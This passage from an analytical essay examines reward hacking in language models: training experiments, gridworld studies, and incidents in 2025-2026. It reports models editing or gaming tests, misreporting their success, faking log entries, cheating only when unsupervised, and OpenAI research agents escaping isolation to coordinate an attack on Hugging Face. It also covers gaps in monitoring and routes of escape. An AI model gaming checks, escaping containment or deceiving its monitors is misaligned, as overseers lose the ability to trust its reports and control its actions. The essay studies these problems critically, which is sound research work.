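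Models that learned about the exploits only from about 70,000 invented documents mostly didn't become more inclined to cheat as a result. After reinforcement learning, however, both OLMo models cheated regularly, while GPT-OSS 20b and 120b failed to learn to use the exploits in two runs each. To measure wider misbehaviour, Golechha and colleagues compared these models with a control that received the same reinforcement learning with the exploits disabled. The exploits increased misbehaviour in some tests, but not consistently.

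GPT-OSS 120b learned to cheat in Yudelson and Ivanov's experiment, where nobody had told it about any exploit, but not in this one, where it had read thousands of documents on the subject. It probably had a better chance of stumbling on an exploit early in Yudelson and Ivanov's experiment, because the tasks had many more kinds of loophole and came in an order that encouraged exploration. Capability can't explain the difference, since both experiments used the same model, and neither can the drift penalty, which both left out.

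*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, reports a more thorough failure to teach models to cheat. The group created roughly 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind had its own faulty checker, and a single secure checker tested whether solutions were correct. The problem descriptions contained clues to the exploits, disguised as log entries or error messages. The group trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on these problems and tried many variations. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits. The gap between the faulty and secure checkers' scores widened a little, but part of it came from genuine attempts whose mistakes the faulty checkers missed.

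EleutherAI then fine-tuned several models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20b each found about 35 per cent of them. When it didn't, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25 per cent of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5 per cent. The two models were about equally able to find these exploits, so they differed in their propensity to use them. Their earlier training presumably explains the difference, but the experiment can't show which part was responsible.

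The failure with Qwen 3 seems to contradict *From Rebound to Remedy*, where Qwen3-8B learned to cheat three-quarters of the time, but the two experiments used different loopholes. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, a single trick worked on every problem, and the model needed no clues to find it. EleutherAI's models had to notice a different weakness in each kind of checker. How readily a model learns to cheat therefore depends on the loophole as well as the model, and an easily found planted loophole will make cheating look more inevitable than it is.

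### Ordinary rewards and rewards that can be gamed

*From Rebound to Remedy* suggests that outcome training does little harm if its tests are secure. *It's Just a Small Weapon* tests this on an agent that edits files and runs commands. The researchers started with two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b that they had trained to follow written rules, including one never to game an evaluation. They then trained each version on coding tasks it could exploit. As a control, they trained each on ordinary bug-fixing tasks and restored the original tests before grading, so the model gained nothing by editing them.

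The researchers measured cheating on about 200 programming tasks from ImpossibleBench, whose tests no honest solution can pass. After the ordinary training, one version of the model cheated on 0.5 per cent of the tasks (a single task) and the other on 6.4 per cent. After training on exploitable tasks, the first version cheated on 52 per cent and the second on 13 per cent. Rewarding exploits therefore increased cheating much more in the first version than in the second.

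Gaming also rose after ordinary training in a different test, where the prompt states a crude way of grading the answer, such as counting the grateful phrases in a thank-you note. The version that had barely cheated on the programming tasks gamed 23 per cent of these prompts before the training and 30 per cent after it. The test had more than a thousand prompts, so chance variation in the answers is unlikely to explain the rise. But the researchers ran the ordinary training only once for each version, so the rise could be peculiar to that run.

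These controls separate the effect of training by reward from the effect of using a reward that can be gamed, which the argument about outcome rewards often confuses. Training by reward makes the behaviour that earns reward more common, and if the reward can be gamed, that behaviour includes exploits. Nearly all the large increases in these experiments came from rewards that could be gamed. Outcome training with secure tests left exploit rates low, with small and uncertain exceptions. So the move from human preferences to outcome rewards created the opportunity for this kind of exploit, but loopholes in particular tasks caused most of the increase.

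Developers can't easily separate tasks with loopholes from tasks without them, because they don't know in advance which are which. Models are often trained to repair bugs in real software projects, and nobody designs these tasks to be exploitable. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models earned rewards on such tasks by looking up the published fix in the project's history or copying code from a leftover build folder. The developers removed the histories and the spare copies and protected the tests.

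*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Xiaomi had the same problem with its model. Xiaomi had a separate agent search the training tasks for leaks, closed the ones it found, and repeated the search until the agent could no longer cheat on any task. This procedure catches only the exploits that the agent can find. A more capable model might find others during training, in which case capability would determine whether an ordinary reward could be gamed.

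### Language models in the gridworlds

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, return to the comparison with game agents by putting language models into the gridworlds that Leike and colleagues built in 2017. The models read the board as text and choose a move at each step, for up to 50 steps, half the original limit. As in the original environments, each gridworld has an observed reward and a hidden one that measures what the designers want.

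Çağatan and Zhao began with four models that had no training on the task. To avoid giving away the safe behaviour, they included only the board, the agent's identity and the available moves in the prompt, with no mention of a goal or reward. In Boat Race, the small version of CoastRunners, the average scores were as follows.

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −19.0 | −14.0 |
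| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.8 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |

Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a reasoning model, completed almost perfect laps. But in an episode that Çağatan and Zhao examine, GPT-5-mini, also a reasoning model, got stuck in a loop after step 36, stepping on and off a single arrow tile until the episode ended. It wrote in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth, but it continued to do so.

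The scores don't support Çağatan and Zhao's description of the loop as reward hacking, although it looks just like the CoastRunners boat's. The boat was gaming its task because it scored highly without racing. In 50 steps, an agent driving perfect laps enters 25 arrow tiles for 75 points and, if it loses a point for each step, finishes with 25. An agent repeating a perfect loop also earns 25. GPT-5-mini averaged only 9.4, far less than the model that did what the designers wanted. For all four models, the hidden reward was higher than the observed one, the opposite of what gaming would produce.

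The missing goal makes "gaming" an even worse description, because a model that knows of neither a goal nor a reward can't be pursuing the reward at the expense of the goal. It is guessing the purpose of the board. Çağatan and Zhao anticipate this objection and report that telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps didn't close the gap with the Thinking version. But the instruction raised the hidden reward by 31 points, more than half the difference between the two models. The model's observed reward also stayed low, so the remaining gap looks like poor navigation.

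A good score can be just as misleading. In another gridworld, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high hidden reward for not resisting a tile that might shut it down, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile, marked with the letter I, for an item to collect.

Some environments did produce gaps in the expected direction. In the tomato garden, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 points of observed reward and 3.4 of hidden reward, which suggests that it sometimes used the bucket. In the environment with the supervisor, its scores were 28.1 and 13.4. The 30-point penalty for the shortcut always counts against the hidden reward, but it counts against the observed reward only in the half of episodes with the supervisor present. Let $a$ be the chance that a model takes the shortcut when the supervisor is absent, $p$ the chance when the supervisor is present, and $B$ its average reward before penalties.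 Ignoring the slightly longer safe route, the average rewards are

$$\text{observed}=B-15p,\qquad \text{hidden}=B-15p-15a$$

The gap between them is $15a$. GPT-5-mini's gap was 14.7, so it took the shortcut almost every time it was unsupervised. But if $B$ is about 40, Çağatan and Zhao's estimate of the maximum, then $p$ is about 0.8, so it usually took the shortcut in front of the supervisor too and was penalised. A model gaming the reward would have taken the long way round whenever the supervisor was there. Çağatan and Zhao also observed that the models ignored the supervisor, but they still treat the gap as evidence of gaming.

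Training on a reward can shape a model's behaviour even if no prompt mentions the reward. Çağatan and Zhao trained four Qwen2.5 models on the observed reward, ranging in size from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before training, all four scored close to the minimum and showed no gap between observed and hidden reward. In Boat Race, all four learned the loop, and the two largest reached about 22 points of observed reward and about zero hidden reward. The term "gaming" fits here as well as it did for the original boat, since the models earned nearly the maximum observed reward without racing.

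Çağatan and Zhao conclude that larger models had the same problem as smaller ones, but the formula suggests that they behaved differently in the supervisor environment. Two of the three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model ended with scores of about 25 observed and 10 hidden, which fits a model that always takes the shortcut. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 observed and 25 hidden, which fits a model that takes it only when nobody is watching. The larger model therefore did better by the designers' own measure, but apparently because it had learned when the shortcut would go unpunished. The figures are rounded, and the largest model's training stopped before its scores had settled, so this interpretation needs checking against records of individual episodes.

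Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to poor exploration, arguing that the models settled on an easy source of reward before they had tried anything better. To fix this, they encouraged the models to explore, gave them a longer memory of their own moves, and calculated credit for each step instead of the whole episode. None of these changes worked, which isn't surprising, because the observed reward gave the models no reason to change. Laps earn no more reward than the loop, and an agent that explored the supervisor environment thoroughly would find that cheating in private earns the most reward.

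Two other gridworlds serve as a partial control, because their reward matches what the designers want. In one, the models had to handle obstacles that moved between training and testing, and the same training worked at every model size. In the other, they had to cross an island to a goal without falling into the water, and exploration was the problem. Most of the models learned to walk straight into the water, because drowning quickly lost them fewer points than wandering about, but one run of the largest model learned to reach the goal.

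## What the precedent implies for learning from deployed systems

AI companies release increasingly capable models one after another, partly to find problems while the stakes are fairly low and fix them before the next release. Whether this works for specification gaming depends on what causes it. The training experiments suggest that loopholes in particular tasks cause most of it, which gives some reason for optimism.

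### The argument for optimism

The optimistic argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Models learn exploits mainly because training rewards them, and developers choose what to reward.
2. Flawed scores had produced exploits in games and simulators for decades, so anyone who knew that record could have predicted the same from language models once developers rewarded them for outcomes.
3. The behaviour also appears in models small enough to train cheaply, so researchers can study its causes and test remedies without a frontier model.
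4. A developer who finds the flawed tasks can repair them, train the next model on the repaired set, and check whether the exploits have gone.
5. Specification gaming is therefore the kind of fault that gradual release should be good at fixing.

The essay *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* ends with 1a3orn's bet that four to ten people, given a random 10 or 20 per cent of the tasks that companies train on, could probably work out within a month or two why models misbehave. 1a3orn also concedes that the persistence of the behaviour is evidence against AI being easy to steer in general.

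The fourth premise can be true without the exploits ever disappearing. Suppose that a developer adds $n$ flawed tasks before each training run, and finds and repairs a share $f$ of all the flawed tasks it then has. The number left over, $L$, settles where

$$L=(1-f)(L+n),\qquad\text{so}\qquad L=\frac{(1-f)\,n}{f}$$

If each run adds 1,000 flawed tasks and the developer repairs 90 per cent of all the flawed tasks, including those left over from earlier runs, the number remaining settles at about 111. If the tasks become more complicated and the developer finds only half of the flaws, it settles at 1,000. OpenAI's experience seems to be similar. The company writes in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that it has patched the vast majority of the exploits it has observed, but that some still slip through, especially as its tasks become more complex and its models more capable.

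### When the training changes

Gradual release relies on each model being a reasonable guide to the next. By 2024, developers had learned from hundreds of millions of conversations that chat assistants flatter people and make things up. Those conversations gave no sign that later models would rewrite the tests that checked their work, because the change in training that caused this had not happened yet. A company that learned only from its users would have prepared for the wrong problem, and the next change in training could surprise it in the same way.

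An optimist can reply that chat assistants were the wrong precedent and that game agents, whose record was public, were a better one. The lesson would be to choose precedents by how a system learns and what it can act on rather than by what the product looks like.

Learning from deployed systems works only if someone has already tried the next training regime. OpenAI now trains some models with a tool for delegating work to other agents and exchanging messages with them. In rare cases during training, agents without this tool improvised their own channels, and OpenAI believes the habit spread from the training with the tool. The hide-and-seek agents of 2019 also cooperated, but they trained as teams, so their exploits gave little reason to expect that agents with separate tasks would cooperate against a shared grader.

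### What the 2016 warning achieved

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, listed reward hacking as one of five practical research problems. Amodei now runs Anthropic. OpenAI published its account of the boat race the same year and referred to it again in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). So the companies that later trained models on exploitable tasks had known about the problem for years, and some of the same people had described it. The problem was foreseeable, but that is not very reassuring, since such a clear warning didn't prevent it.

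In the companies' defence, they could learn from the warning to expect flawed rewards, but not which of their rewards were flawed. Even careful people write broken tasks, and 1a3orn gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems reviewed by experts, in which Epoch found errors in about a third of the official solutions. OpenAI adds that unstable infrastructure breaks some tasks during large training runs, and that cheating is hard to distinguish from the clever shortcuts people want from an agent.

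This defence seems fair, but it weakens the argument for optimism. Knowing that a kind of flaw will occur doesn't fix it. Someone still has to detect each instance, and the company has to act on what they find. The events of 2025 and 2026 show how well detection and response worked in practice.

### Special cases in Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the document about risks and tests released with the model in February 2025, admitted that the model sometimes passed tests by returning the expected values or by changing the tests. According to a passage quoted in an online post, *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, user testing had missed the behaviour because it was rare in normal use and mostly followed several failed attempts at a programming task. Anthropic's automatic classifiers found it in records of the model's training. Partial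 fixes followed, and later Claude models hardly ever used exploits on Thaman's standard tasks.

This is the clearest case of correction working. Anthropic detected a behaviour and attributed it partly to its own rewards, and later models did it much less. However, the decisive evidence came from training records, so the case is better support for inspecting training than for learning from users.

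Release can still expose behaviour that testing misses. If a model cheats in one ordinary session in 10,000, 1,000 test sessions have about a 90 per cent chance of including no cases, while a million sessions after release will include about 100. But users may not notice, because a program that cheats its tests looks like one that works, so someone has to read the records. The research organisation Transluce did this for real coding sessions and, as Rogero reports, often found agents overstating their success or weakening the checks on their work. Nearly 2 per cent of the sessions included a severe case.

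A developer can also conclude too early that it has fixed a problem. Rogero describes what Anthropic found when it applied RLHF to a model that had learned to exploit its training tasks and to misbehave more widely. The training removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex work. Anthropic's own record is also mixed. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in most attempts at one of METR's hard programming tasks, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

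### A measurement spoiled by cheating

METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half of the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got very different answers depending on how it treated the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
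|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and on the general trend in AI progress to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Developers choose safeguards partly by measuring what a model can do. If cheating makes those measurements unreliable, gradual release gives developers less information about how to prepare for the next model.

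This looks like a failure to correct the behaviour. A year after METR reported o3's cheating, a new OpenAI model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with the same software. METR cautions that prompts and task wording also affect such rates, so the model's training may not fully explain the result. The problem extended beyond OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises a study of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, describes agents routinely taking deceptive or overreaching actions on hard tasks.

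Detecting misbehaviour worked better than correcting it. METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. It credited OpenAI with not training against the model's written reasoning, because such training might have taught the model to hide its intentions. Rogero cites an experiment in which models trained this way did learn to hide their reasoning and kept cheating. METR warned that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. One reason to treat METR's reassurance with caution is that OpenAI had to approve the text, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

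### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. The agents ran with reduced safeguards in environments that were supposed to be isolated, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

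Many of the agents had tasks with no honest solution. They had worked out the answers by other means but believed that the automatic scorer would also check their methods. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for solutions. In either case, the agents were only trying to pass a test, and the effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they had found the answers.

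Impossible tasks seem to have mattered a lot. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved.

The cause also looks much like the one in the argument for optimism. METR's investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour, but OpenAI looked into it and found that similar cheating had earned rewards and become more common during training that contributed to the main model. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received the reward.

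OpenAI repeatedly failed to correct the agents' behaviour before the attack. An OpenAI team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed the evaluations, but the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Better theory would hardly have helped, because people had already seen the behaviour and the company did not respond adequately.

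OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for, so the claim is weak evidence of how the system would handle something unfamiliar. The records that monitors rely on may also become less dependable. METR found faked entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. All the faked entries were small tests, and wherever the agents explained their interest in tampering, they wanted to deceive the scorer, not people.

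The intrusion also shows a limit of learning from deployed systems, because the main model was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A product can therefore behave well while the same model, with more freedom and more time to reason, behaves very differently inside the company.

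Whether anyone could have foreseen the attack depends on how specific the prediction had to be. The 2016 warning covers agents that cheat a scorer, but not hundreds of agents organising themselves to do it, or agents that join an attack they recognise as outside their task. In a post titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of METR's investigators warned that the attack might be the last warning shot. OpenAI's technical report calls it an outlier that required a rare combination of circumstances. By October, though, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Some of those incidents may have been trivial, but the number makes it harder to regard unauthorised activity as rare.

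### The pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI shut down the main model behind the intrusion in July. According to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*, the company announced in August that it had also paused reinforcement learning on new models for two weeks to strengthen its security and monitoring. About a month later, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident, but its security improvements had not prevented a similar escape.

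A second pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said the agents escaped and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, separately reported weaknesses from an earlier review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified the fixes.

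The second pause shows that a company will stop training when its models escape, which was not obvious beforehand. It does not yet show whether correction works, and stronger isolation, like Thaman's defences, doesn't make a model less inclined to cheat.

Another of OpenAI's measures does address the cause. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Rewarding a model for admitting failure always requires knowing which tasks are impossible, but the 198 unsolved tasks could include some that a better model would solve.

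In September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Testing before release caught the problem, but correction during training had failed, unless OpenAI had trained most of the model before it changed its methods. As with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the developer learned about the problem from its own tests rather than from the public.

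### Low scores in December

The most encouraging numbers come from the security company Gray Swan, which published test results for many current models in December 2026. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives exploit rates of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. The rate was 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

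*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios and five repeats. That suggests about 125 runs per model, so GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating rate of 0.8 per cent would be a single run. Its true rate could be as high as about 4 per cent, so the test can't show whether OpenAI's model or Anthropic's cheats less, but the gap between them and the other two companies' models is far too large to be chance.

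Correction may well have worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had embarrassing incidents to learn from. But METR had warned in June about this sort of sudden improvement. Gray Swan's scores can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra has stopped cheating or has become better at recognising tests. Equally low rates on tasks as hard as METR's and in OpenAI's records of internal use would be more convincing. The high rates at xAI and Google are less ambiguous. Both companies had access to the same public record, so one company's experience evidently doesn't correct another company's models.

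Outsiders may soon have fewer models to test. According to a Chinese news article, *OpenAI、Anthropic 内部出现分歧* (郑, 2026), Axios reported in November that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI had proposed keeping unreleased models inside the company or even pausing further training. Keeping a model in-house protects the public from its mistakes, but then only the developer can find them. At OpenAI, the warnings in May and June came from inside the company.
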